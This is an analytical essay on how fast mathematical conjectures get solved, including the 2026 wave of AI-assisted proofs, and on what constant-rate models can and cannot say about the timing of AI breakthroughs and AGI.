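Lists of great discoveries depend on someone's opinion of what was great, and they can't include breakthroughs that haven't happened yet. Mathematical conjectures largely avoid both problems. A conjecture is a precise statement that mathematicians think may be true but haven't proved. The date it was first stated is usually known, and mathematicians normally come to agree on whether a proof or disproof has settled it. They also keep lists of open conjectures, so a researcher can measure how long the unsolved ones have lasted as well as how long the solved ones took.

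The constant-rate model makes two predictions about a list of mathematical conjectures. The first is that a conjecture that has been open for a century is as likely to be resolved in the coming year as one that has been open for a decade. The second is that this chance is the same in 2026 as it was in 1950. Three studies of waiting times are relevant to the first prediction but could not settle it, and the second prediction failed in 2026.

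### Eighteen solved problems

The earliest of the three studies concerned P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In New Scientist in December 2010, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland gave a roughly 50% chance that someone would settle it by 2024. According to *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012), they used the spread of waiting times for 18 solved mathematical problems to estimate how long P versus NP would remain unsolved.

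A reader objected that the sample left out every problem still open. Suppose mathematicians posed 1,000 conjectures 50 years ago, and each has had a constant 0.01-per-year rate of being solved. About 393 would now be solved, after an average of 23 years. The true average wait is 100 years, but the solved conjectures exclude every wait longer than 50 years.

A sample of well-known problems can also be biased in the other direction, because a problem that stays open for a century becomes famous, while few people remember one that was solved within a year. With only 18 problems, it is hard to tell which bias is larger.

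### 144 conjectures, solved and open

Hisano and Sornette took Wikipedia's list of about 160 conjectures and looked up when each one was posed and when it was solved, if it had been. They dropped 16 with uncertain dates. Of the remaining 144, mathematicians had solved 60 by January 2012, and 84 were still open.

The number of new conjectures had grown by about 2% a year, close to the growth of the world's population. Most conjectures on the list are therefore fairly young, and a young conjecture can't yet have had a long wait. If new conjectures grow at rate a, and f(τ) is the true distribution of waits, the waits seen among solved conjectures follow:

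f(τ) × e^(−aτ)

If conjectures are solved at a constant rate of 0.01 a year and the number posed each year grows at a rate of 0.02, the observed waits follow an exponential distribution with a rate of 0.03 a year. Their average is about 33 years, a third of the true average of 100.

Comparing solved with open conjectures can correct for this. Under a constant solution rate λ and steady growth at rate a, the ratio of solved to open conjectures settles at λ/a. Wikipedia probably omits many conjectures that were solved quickly, so Hisano and Sornette removed all waits under 20 years, which leaves the expected ratio unchanged. That left 42 solved conjectures and 80 open ones, so λ is about 0.02 × 42/80, or 0.0105 a year. Their simulations gave 0.01 a year, implying an average wait of 100 years and a half-life (the time by which half of all conjectures are solved) of 69 years.

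Three other distributions fitted about as well as the constant-rate model, including a lognormal, whose hazard rises at first and later falls. For a conjecture that is 41 years old, as P versus NP was in 2012, the chance of a solution within 12 years is 11% with a constant rate and 12% with the lognormal. But for a conjecture that has been open for 200 years, the chance of a solution in the next 50 is 39% with a constant rate and 25% with the lognormal. We can't tell from the data which model is right, so we also can't tell whether old conjectures are harder than young ones. Hisano and Sornette said they could not reject the constant rate, which is much weaker than confirming it.

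About half a dozen solved conjectures fitted the constant-rate model badly. The honeycomb conjecture, which says that hexagons divide a surface into equal areas with the least total boundary, dates from 36 BCE or earlier, and Thomas Hales proved it in 1999. At a constant rate of 0.01 a year, fewer than one conjecture in 600 million would stay unsolved that long. But hardly anyone was trying to prove it for most of that time.

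### A half-life of 117 years

AI Impacts made its own list of conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated it in 2020. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the data closely.

The team used the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers developed for trials in which some patients are still alive at the end. It counts each open conjecture for as long as it has been observed. Suppose a list has five conjectures. Three were resolved at the ages of 10, 30 and 60 years, and two are still open at 20 and 80. At age 10, one of the five is resolved, so 4/5 remain open. The open 20-year-old conjecture then leaves the calculation, because nobody knows when it will be resolved. At age 30, one of the remaining three is resolved, and at age 60, one of the remaining two. The estimated share that stays open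 beyond 60 years is therefore 4/5 × 2/3 × 1/2, or 27%, whereas ignoring the open conjectures would give an estimate of zero.

"An average wait of 100 years" and "a half-life of 117 years" sound like nearly the same result, but an average wait is longer than a half-life. In the same units, the two studies differ considerably:

| | Hisano and Sornette | AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per year | 0.010 | 0.0059 |
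| Half-life | 69 years | 117 years |
| Average wait | 100 years | 169 years |
| Chance that an open conjecture falls within ten years | 9.5% | 5.8% |

With 42 solved conjectures, chance alone could move Hisano and Sornette's rate by about a third either way, which is not quite enough to explain the gap. The method probably accounts for much of it. AI Impacts fitted its curve in a spreadsheet, which gave the few very old conjectures as much influence as the many younger ones. That weighting lowers the estimated rate if conjectures that last for centuries are unusually hard. Bergal also warns that people may remember old conjectures mainly if someone solved them, which would raise it.

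Whether old conjectures are harder is also relevant to a puzzle in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (Lipton, 2019), a blog post written with a colleague. Lindy's law gives any conjecture a 75% chance of lasting at least another third of its present age. If conjectures are resolved at a constant rate of 1% a year, one that is 87 years old also has about a 75% chance of lasting another third of its age, or 29 years. The two forecasts diverge for older conjectures. A 300-year-old conjecture has a 75% chance of lasting another century under Lindy's law and a 37% chance at the constant rate.

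Lipton and his colleague concluded that at least one line of reasoning must be flawed. Both can be useful if conjectures differ in difficulty, because the average rate describes newly posed conjectures, and those still open after 300 years are mostly hard.

### A 41% forecast that should have been 11%

Hisano and Sornette ended their paper by estimating a 41% chance that someone would solve P versus NP by 2024. They thought the magazine's 50% figure was optimistic but of the right order of magnitude.

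They didn't show how they arrived at 41%, but Stephen Cook stated the problem precisely in 1971, 53 years before 2024, and 1 − e^(−0.53) is 41%. That would have been the right forecast in 1971. By 2012, 41 of those years had passed without a solution, and a memoryless model ignores them. The chance of a solution in the remaining 12 years was 1 − e^(−0.12), or 11%.

Hisano and Sornette say that their 41% figure also allows for growth in the number of mathematicians, but such growth is too slow to explain it. If the rate had risen from 0.01 in 2012 at 1.8% a year, their estimate of world population growth, the chance by 2024 would have been 12.5%. To reach 41%, the rate would have needed to average 0.044 over the 12 years. For the New Scientist forecast, which looked 14 years ahead, the constant-rate model gives 13%.

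The start date of this problem is debatable. Lipton also counts from 1956, when Kurt Gödel described the question in a letter to John von Neumann. With a known constant rate, the start date doesn't affect a forecast made today. Under Lindy's law, using the earlier date raises the median remaining wait in 2026 from 55 years to 70.

No solution appeared in 2024, which was the likely outcome under the corrected forecast. P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, according to a Yam News report on the seven Millennium Prize problems.

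### Erdős problems and the old rate

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed more than a thousand problems, ranging from curiosities to central questions in number theory and combinatorics. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began to catalogue them online. By August 2026 the catalogue listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. At a rate of 1% a year, mathematicians should solve six or seven of the 652 open problems annually.

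The catalogue's raw totals are a poor measure of the rate. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems moved from "open" to "solved". The site listed fewer than 1,000 problems at the time, so the old rate predicts at most 17. But some of the 111 had been solved years earlier without anyone updating the list. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reported in early 2026 that AI tools had helped move about 100 more to "solved" since October 2025, mostly by finding solutions that were already in print.

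AI began producing new solutions soon afterwards. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved problem 728 more or less on its own on January 4, 2026. That month a team led by Google DeepMind announced that its Gemini model, run on 700 problems listed as open, had solved four and found existing solutions to nine more. In May another DeepMind team reported solutions to 9 of 353 problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) found in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved.

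The best test uses a list of problems drawn up in advance. In August 2026 Bloom chose 68 of the hardest and most interesting open problems for an Epoch AI benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 17 of them as solved by October 29, including any that people solved without AI. If each problem had a 1% chance of being solved per year, the chance of at least one solution in those three months would have been only 16%.

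Many of the 17 were resolved on a single day, October 6, when OpenAI released results on 372 open problems after trying its unreleased model on about 4,000. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the 372, about 234, were fully solved. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing.

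The last column of this table shows how long the old rate would take to produce the same share of solutions:

| Who tried | Open problems | Solved | Date | Years needed at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 700 | 4 | January 2026 | 0.6 |
| Google DeepMind | 353 | 9 | May 2026 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | about 4,000 | about 234 | October 6, 2026 | 6 |
| Anyone | 68 hard ones | 17 | August to October 29, 2026 | 29 |

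The solutions in the October release were also far from independent, because one model produced them all. A forecaster has to decide whether to count them as hundreds of events or as a single event, the arrival of a much better solver.

Repeated attempts by a single model support the second reading. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problem 74 in all six of its attempts and problem 126 in all four. It solved three others in some attempts, but 172 attempts on most of the remaining problems produced no solutions. About 7% of all these attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance of success, six successes in six attempts would happen about once in seven million tries. For a given model, then, some problems are easy and others are nearly hopeless, so more attempts add little, and solving a hard problem largely requires waiting for a better model.

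### Four famous conjectures in six months

Some of mathematics' best-known conjectures also fell in 2026:

| Conjecture | Posed | Settled | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | 1946 | Disproved, May 2026 | 80 years |
| Jacobian | 1939 | Disproved in three or more dimensions, July 2026 | 87 years |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | Proved, November 2026 | 167 years |
| Polynomial Hirsch | 1957, in its original form | Disproved, November 2026 | 69 years |

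The unit distance conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that a slightly skewed square grid was close to the best arrangement. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that an internal OpenAI model found a better one and that nine outside mathematicians checked the proof.

According to the Jacobian conjecture, a map built from polynomials has a polynomial inverse whenever a certain determinant is a nonzero constant. Bespoke Labs' *ConjectureBench* dates it to 1939. On July 19, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a three-dimensional counterexample that he had found with Claude Fable 5.

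In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed a limit on the number of edges needed to get from one corner of a high-dimensional polyhedron to another. Francisco Santos disproved the exact limit in 2010, but that left a weaker version, which allowed any polynomial number of edges. *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*, by therandomarchivist, reports that OpenAI disproved the weaker version on November 24. The day before, Anthropic had published Claude's proof of Valiant's conjecture, a 1979 problem related to P versus NP about how hard polynomials are to compute.

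Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spread out, on November 20. They wrote the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. According to the article, two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day.

All four conjectures in the table were resolved within about six months of each other. These dates are far more informative than the conjectures' ages, which average 101 years, almost exactly the average wait that Hisano and Sornette estimated. The ages alone could be taken as support for a constant rate of 0.01 per year. A study that pools waiting times from different centuries can easily miss a change that affects every open conjecture at once.

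The Millennium Prize problems are a fairer test than four striking results picked after the fact, because the Clay Mathematics Institute chose all seven in 2000. A constant rate of 1% a year per problem fits the record through 2025 well. It predicts one or two solutions, and one problem, the Poincaré conjecture, was solved. At that rate, the chance that two or more of the remaining six would be solved in 2026 was about 0.2%, but OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September, and the Riemann hypothesis was solved in November.

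Few people predicted this. In August The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* described the remaining Millennium problems as out of reach for AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that a panel of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. At the old rate, the chance of solving at least one of five open problems in a full year is only about 5%, so the panel's forecast already implied a much higher rate, though still too low.

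Forecasters had a warning in this case, because OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that mathematicians regarded as a stepping stone to the full one. Yet Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that, a week before the full proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

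### Neglected problems and problems that resisted

A problem can stay open for 50 years because it is hard or because nobody works on it. Tao made this point in January about the Erdős problems. He thought many of the easier ones had never received serious study, and that AI could solve only 1% to 2% of the open ones with little human help. Adamczewski and Bloom likewise say that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only slight changes to well-known techniques.

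Hardly anyone attempts a neglected problem, so its age is poor evidence of how hard it is. Cheap attempts by AI can greatly raise the yearly rate at which such problems are solved, even if AI is no better at mathematics than the people who ignored them. Running DeepMind's agent cost a few hundred dollars per problem in May.

Famous problems had already attracted many good attempts, so a sudden run of solutions suggests the chance per attempt has risen too. Bloom explained how this could have happened with the unit distance conjecture. To find the solution, a person had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, think of moving the construction into more exotic number systems, and know a specialised branch of number theory. The AI met all four conditions, but if one mathematician in five met each, and the conditions were independent, only one in 625 would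 meet them all.

AI solved the easy problems first. In early 2026, Scientific American still wrote that AI was nowhere near solving major open problems, and the unit distance result came about three months later. The problems AI solved that winter were obscure, but a forecaster who dismissed the solutions for that reason would not have expected the unit distance result.

People may also have been getting closer to proving the Riemann hypothesis on their own. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI, but he said it was far from ready and had many problems. The draft is therefore weak evidence that the hypothesis would have been resolved soon anyway.

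### How slowly a constant-rate forecaster learns

The standard method of treating the rate as unknown and updating on new results responds far too slowly to a change like this. Hisano and Sornette's 60 solutions, at a rate of 0.01 a year, imply a record of about 6,000 conjecture-years, where one conjecture-year is one conjecture open for one year. Bloom's 68 problems added 17 solutions in about 17 conjecture-years. A forecaster who pooled the two records would raise the rate from 1% a year to (60 + 17) / (6,000 + 17), or about 1.3%, although the latest three months suggest a rate about a hundred times the old one.

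The calculation is wrong because it gives a solution in 1930 the same weight as one in October 2026. A forecaster who allows for sudden changes should give recent results more weight and ask what produced them. A short record can jump by luck alone, but luck cannot plausibly explain 17 solutions when 0.17 were expected at the old rate.

The new rate may not last. At the recent pace, about two-thirds of the remaining 51 hard Erdős problems would be solved within a year, but the easiest have probably been solved already. For P versus NP, the closest comparison is the Millennium list, which had two solutions in about six problem-years in 2026. That record is compatible with anywhere from a 4% to a 70% chance of a solution to P versus NP in the coming year. The Millennium problems still open are probably harder than the two that were solved, which favours the lower end, but even 4% is four times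 the old rate.

Bergal suggested using conjectures to estimate how long theoretical problems in AI might take, to the extent that the two are similar. One important difference is how easily ideas can be tested. A computer can check a proof written in Lean, so an AI system can try many ideas and learn reliably which ones work. Testing a new way to train AI models requires expensive experiments, and a method that works in small models may fail in large ones. The breakthrough rate in AI research could jump as it did in mathematics, but the mathematical results alone don't show that it has.

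## Why a rate cannot date a specific breakthrough

A forecaster can correctly predict how many breakthroughs a field will have and still have little idea when a particular one will come. At a rate of 1% a year per conjecture, someone in 1950 could have expected mathematicians to settle about half of the open conjectures by 2020, but could not have used the rate to identify which ones.

An AI forecaster may want to know when the field will next have a breakthrough of any kind, when a specific breakthrough will arrive (such as a way for models to keep learning after training), or when AI will reach a milestone such as AGI. The milestone may need that specific breakthrough, a different one, several or none. Counting past breakthroughs directly estimates only how often breakthroughs of any kind arrive.

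### When only some breakthroughs count

Suppose breakthroughs arrive at rate λ, and each has a chance q of being the one that a goal needs, whatever the others turn out to be. The chance of exactly n breakthroughs in t years is e^(−λt)(λt)^n / n!, and the chance that none of those n is the needed one is (1 − q)^n. Multiplying the two and adding up over every possible n gives:

P(needed breakthrough still missing after t years) = e^(−λt) × e^(λt(1−q)) = e^(−λqt)

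The wait for the needed breakthrough is therefore memoryless too, but its rate is λq instead of λ. With λ = 0.1 a year and q = 1/5, the rate is 0.02 a year. The average wait is then 50 years, and the chance that the breakthrough comes within ten years is 18%. On average, four other breakthroughs come first.

| Share of breakthroughs that would do (q) | Average wait | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 30 years |
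|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 years | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 2 | 20 years | 39% | 78% |
| 1 in 5 | 50 years | 18% | 45% |
| 1 in 20 | 200 years | 5% | 14% |
| None | Never arrives | 0% | 0% |

We can't determine q from a list of past breakthroughs, because the one we need hasn't happened yet. None of the six AI landmarks on Scott Alexander's list gave models continual learning. But even if each breakthrough had a 39% chance of being the needed one (q = 39%), there would still be a 5% chance that none of the six was, so the record rules out only the highest values of q and is consistent with zero.

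For some goals q is zero. Geometers spent about two thousand years looking for a way to trisect any angle with ruler and compass, and made many other discoveries in that time. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no such method exists.

The possibility that q is zero matters most for long forecasts. If a forecaster thinks q is equally likely to be 2/5 or zero, the average is still 1/5, and the chance of the needed breakthrough within ten years is 16%, close to the 18% for a known q of 1/5. Within a century, the chance is 49%, compared with 86% for the known q, and the average wait is infinite.

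A milestone can also depend on several breakthroughs. If any one of three would be enough, and each has a q of 1/5, their rates add up to 0.06 a year and the chance of reaching the milestone within ten years is 45%. If the milestone needs all three, in any order, the chance is only 0.6%, because each has an 18% chance of arriving in that time and 0.18³ is about 0.006. Two people who agree on how often breakthroughs come and how likely each of the three is can therefore give ten-year forecasts that differ by a factor of 75 if one thinks any of the three is enough and the other thinks all three are needed.

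### Lottery tickets and light bulbs

Davidson's model gives every year the same unknown chance of producing AGI. In a forum discussion of the model, one commenter called the equal chances "obvious nonsense". Equal chances would mean that a failed year leaves the field no closer to AGI.

Another commenter replied that many models of innovation treat each paper, patent or experiment as a lottery ticket. The critic accepted this for success defined loosely, since a paper published now might well have the same chance of reaching some number of citations as one published thirty years ago. But AGI is a specific goal that people chose in advance. The critic argued that the earliest attempts at such inventions had essentially no chance, and that later ones had little more until the prerequisites were in place, after which success became nearly inevitable.

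The defender answered that "AI" names a goal rather than a specific thing, and people will apply the name to whatever works. The defender also cited Thomas Edison's search for a light bulb filament. Edison tried thousands of plant materials, but he would have succeeded at once if he had started with carbonised cotton thread. The critic responded that Edison came very late in the bulb's development. Thousands of ancient Greek inventors could have worked for centuries without producing an electric bulb. Humphry Davy made a wire glow in the early nineteenth century, and inventors had dozens of working designs by the time Edison found one cheap and durable enough to mass-produce.

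The critic is right about the whole history of the light bulb. A constant rate fitted to the period since ancient Greece would have been far too high for most of that time and far too low at the end. But the critic identified the threshold "in hindsight". Someone in 1800 couldn't have known whether the hidden prerequisites would take ten years or a hundred. The pattern also comes from inventions that eventually arrived, while people who are still looking for something may be just short of the threshold or looking for something impossible.

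The defender is right that a broad goal is easier to reach than a named invention. Arc lamps gave people electric light decades before Edison's bulb, so forecasters should have expected a much shorter wait for "electric light" than for "a cheap incandescent bulb". Most people likewise define AGI by what a system can do, so any design that can do it counts. This answers the complaint that AGI is one preselected thing, but not the complaint about early attempts.

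Even Edison's search wasn't quite memoryless. If 3 of 6,000 materials would work and he never tested one twice, the chance of success per test would have doubled after 3,000 failures. A constant chance is a good approximation early in such a search, or when the list of materials is so long that failures hardly shorten it.

### Rutherford, Szilard and "moonshine"

A physicist famously dismissed a breakthrough just before it came. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke in Leicester about changing one element into another. He said that anyone who looked to such changes for a source of power "was talking moonshine", according to the next day's report in The Times, reproduced in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011).

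Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin, read about the speech in London and kept thinking about it on his walks. As he crossed a street, it occurred to him that some element might give off two neutrons for each one it absorbed. A large enough mass of that element could then sustain a chain reaction and release energy on an industrial scale. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates the idea to September 12, the day after Rutherford spoke, although Szilard later recalled only that it came to him around the autumn.

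How quickly Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy was proved wrong depends on what counts as the breakthrough. Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction within a day or a few weeks of the speech. But he knew of no element that could sustain one, and beryllium, which he favoured, can't. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the process he needed, in December 1938. The first working chain reaction came on December 2, 1942, more than nine years after the speech.

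Rutherford may also have meant something narrower. In the version that Badash (1986) quotes, he referred only to "the means at present at our disposal". He was discussing reactions set off by beams of protons, and as Backreaction points out, he was right that these are a hopeless source of power. But according to a biography published in 1939, he added that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy to a commercially valuable extent. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford foresaw a terrible weapon and deliberately played down the prospect, in which case his public statement was not his real forecast.

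The episode does show that an expert can judge every known route correctly and still be wrong about whether the goal can be reached, because the judgment doesn't cover routes nobody has thought of. The neutron was already public knowledge. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), Nature's report on the meeting, calls it "a very powerful weapon of research" shortly before repeating the warning about moonshine. Szilard's idea required no new experiment, so nobody watching the field from outside would have seen it coming.

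A story about experts wrongly dismissing an idea can't show how often they make that mistake. People retell such stories because the dismissal was wrong, and seldom talk about dismissals that were right. Suppose experts dismiss a thousand ideas as out of reach. If 1% of the ideas succeed within a decade, there will be ten striking stories, and if 20% succeed, two hundred. Either number is enough to fill a book, so we can't tell from the stories whether the experts are reliable. To find out, someone would have to record the dismissals before the outcomes are known, then count how many were wrong.

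A single outcome is weak evidence about how good a forecast was, even a numerical one. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of If Anyone Builds It, a website about the dangers of AI, reports that Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when asked, said he meant 10%. Four years after the discovery of fission, he led the team that achieved one. A physicist who had said 50% would have done better, but would have given the outcome only five times the probability Fermi did, and events with a 10% chance happen often.

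### What researchers think is missing

Several prominent researchers have said that AGI needs further breakthroughs, but some describe them more precisely than others. Demis Hassabis thinks that "maybe we need one or two more". In a January 2026 interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he named continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of context, and long-term reasoning and planning as the areas where they are needed. He said that scaling up existing ideas might be enough, but he leaned towards thinking it would not be.

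Hassabis listed abilities but didn't identify a discovery that would supply them, and he said nobody had yet solved continual learning. Naming the abilities makes his list easier to check than a bare count of missing breakthroughs, but it doesn't make it easier to predict when any of them will arrive.

Demis Hassabis's forecast for AGI moved much earlier during 2026. In January he put AGI five to ten years away, and his definition included inventing new theories of physics and matching human physical skill. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) contrasts this with a talk a few months later in which Hassabis expected AGI in about 2030, give or take a year. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the field, sides with the slower forecast. By October Hassabis expected AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026),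 which attributes part of his confidence to progress with AI agents.

The list of missing abilities had hardly changed. In April, The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* listed continual learning, long-term planning, better memory and greater consistency. Tom's Guide still treated much the same problems as unsolved in October. Hassabis doesn't seem to consider any of them solved, but he seems to have become more confident that researchers will solve them soon.

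The constant-rate model shows how large that change was. If the middle of each forecast is its median and one breakthrough is missing, five to ten years implies that needed breakthroughs come about once every 11 years on average, while two to three years implies one every 3.6 years. If two are missing, the average intervals are 4.5 and 1.5 years. If only one in five breakthroughs counts towards AGI, the October forecast of two to three years, with one missing, would require about 1.4 breakthroughs of all kinds each year. Hassabis can reasonably reply that his researchers aim at known gaps, so well over one in five of their breakthroughs should count, but the historical rate can't support that claim about q, the share that count.

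Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that today's models generalise "dramatically worse than people". A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, without anyone scoring each attempt. People also learn mathematics and coding well, though evolution can't have prepared them for either, so he suspects that they use some better principle of learning. He said he had opinions about what that principle was, but that circumstances made it hard to discuss. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years.

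Outsiders can't tell how close Sutskever is to a breakthrough. He told Patel that testing a new idea doesn't require the largest computers, since the original transformer experiments used no more than 64 chips. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports that Nvidia invested in SSI in July 2026 after a rare look at its secret research, and that Sutskever said only that the company had research worth scaling. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* later described rumours of a model that updates itself as it reads, while Sutskever stayed silent. If the rumours were true, a breakthrough that others were still forecasting had already happened.

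Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found AMI Labs, said in a September 2026 lecture that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He proposes "world models" that learn an internal picture of their surroundings and predict what will happen in it, and he has an architecture for them called JEPA. In a speech in Seoul that October, reported by ITHome, he predicted that the next breakthrough would come from such systems. He accepts that language models do well at coding and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but thinks most of the real world is less predictable.

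Hassabis rejects LeCun's view that language models are a dead end, and is sure that large foundation models will be a key component of AGI. The two could agree on every date in the history of AI and still disagree about the forecast, because they disagree about which breakthroughs lead to AGI. A new way to give a language model memory could be one of the last missing pieces for Hassabis, but LeCun wouldn't count it as a step toward AGI.

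### A milestone without an identified breakthrough

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which the player explores small interactive environments to work out their rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1%. A forecaster might well have concluded that a high score needed a breakthrough. If such breakthroughs came at an average rate of one per decade, the chance of one by November was about 6%.

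In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Astra reached 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Developers had released several new models since March, but no single identified breakthrough accounts for the rise. One of the companies may have kept one secret. Even so, someone who waited to see a breakthrough before expecting high scores would have failed to predict the milestone.

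The two Astra scores also show how much a date can depend on the wording of a forecast. In November, the same model got a perfect score on one setup and fell 30 points short on the standard one. A forecast that AI would get a perfect score would therefore have come true that month only if it allowed nonstandard setups.

Test scores also don't determine what a model is good for. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, judged Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and kept using an older Claude model for most of his work. He also warned that AI will gain abilities "in ways you were not considering in advance". A list of missing breakthroughs may therefore include some that turn out to be unnecessary and leave out others that nobody has thought of.

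### How little one outcome shows about a rate

Suppose one forecaster thinks breakthroughs come every ten years on average, another thinks every twenty, and ten years pass without one. The chance of such a gap is 37% if the average is ten years and 61% if it is twenty. The empty decade therefore favours the longer average by only 1.65 to 1. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now give the longer one a probability of 62%.

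A longer record helps, but slowly. After n breakthroughs in t years, the odds in favour of the ten-year interval have changed by a factor of:

2^n × e^(−0.05t)

Each breakthrough doubles the odds that breakthroughs come every ten years on average rather than every twenty, and each year that passes lowers those odds by about 5%. Starting from even odds, if the ten-year average is correct, it takes about 155 years and 15 or 16 breakthroughs at the expected pace to reach 20 to 1 in its favor. If the twenty-year average is correct, it takes about 195 years and ten breakthroughs to reach 20 to 1 in favor of that average. AI research alone can't supply that much evidence in time to be useful.

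Forecasts of a named breakthrough are harder still to test. Going ten years without it is only 1.1 times as likely if the average wait is 100 years as if it is 50. A named breakthrough also happens at most once, so the record can never contain more than one completed wait. The P versus NP forecasts had the same problem. The lack of a solution by 2024 favours the corrected forecast of 11% over the published 41% by just 1.5 to 1.

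### What a rate is good for

A rate gives the chance of a breakthrough within a given period, which is enough for many decisions. Suppose a government agency needs three years to prepare for a milestone that any breakthrough would bring, and breakthroughs come once a decade on average. The milestone has a 26% chance of arriving before the agency is ready. It also has a 37% chance of not arriving within ten years, by which time the agency may have lost its budget and its best staff. If only one breakthrough in five would bring the milestone, these chances are 6% and 82%.

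An agency that planned for the average date would be poorly prepared if the breakthrough came early or late. It would do better to finish the cheapest and most urgent preparations first, and to choose measures it can afford to maintain for decades.

A rate also lets people score forecasts in bulk. If a forecaster makes a hundred predictions and gives each a 10% chance, about ten should come true, and the number should fall between 5 and 16 roughly 19 times in 20. If the real chance were 20%, more than 16 would come true about four times in five, so the error would probably show. The predictions can cover many fields and kinds of breakthrough, but they have to be largely independent, because scoring a hundred forecasts that all depend on whether one new AI model works is closer to scoring a single forecast.
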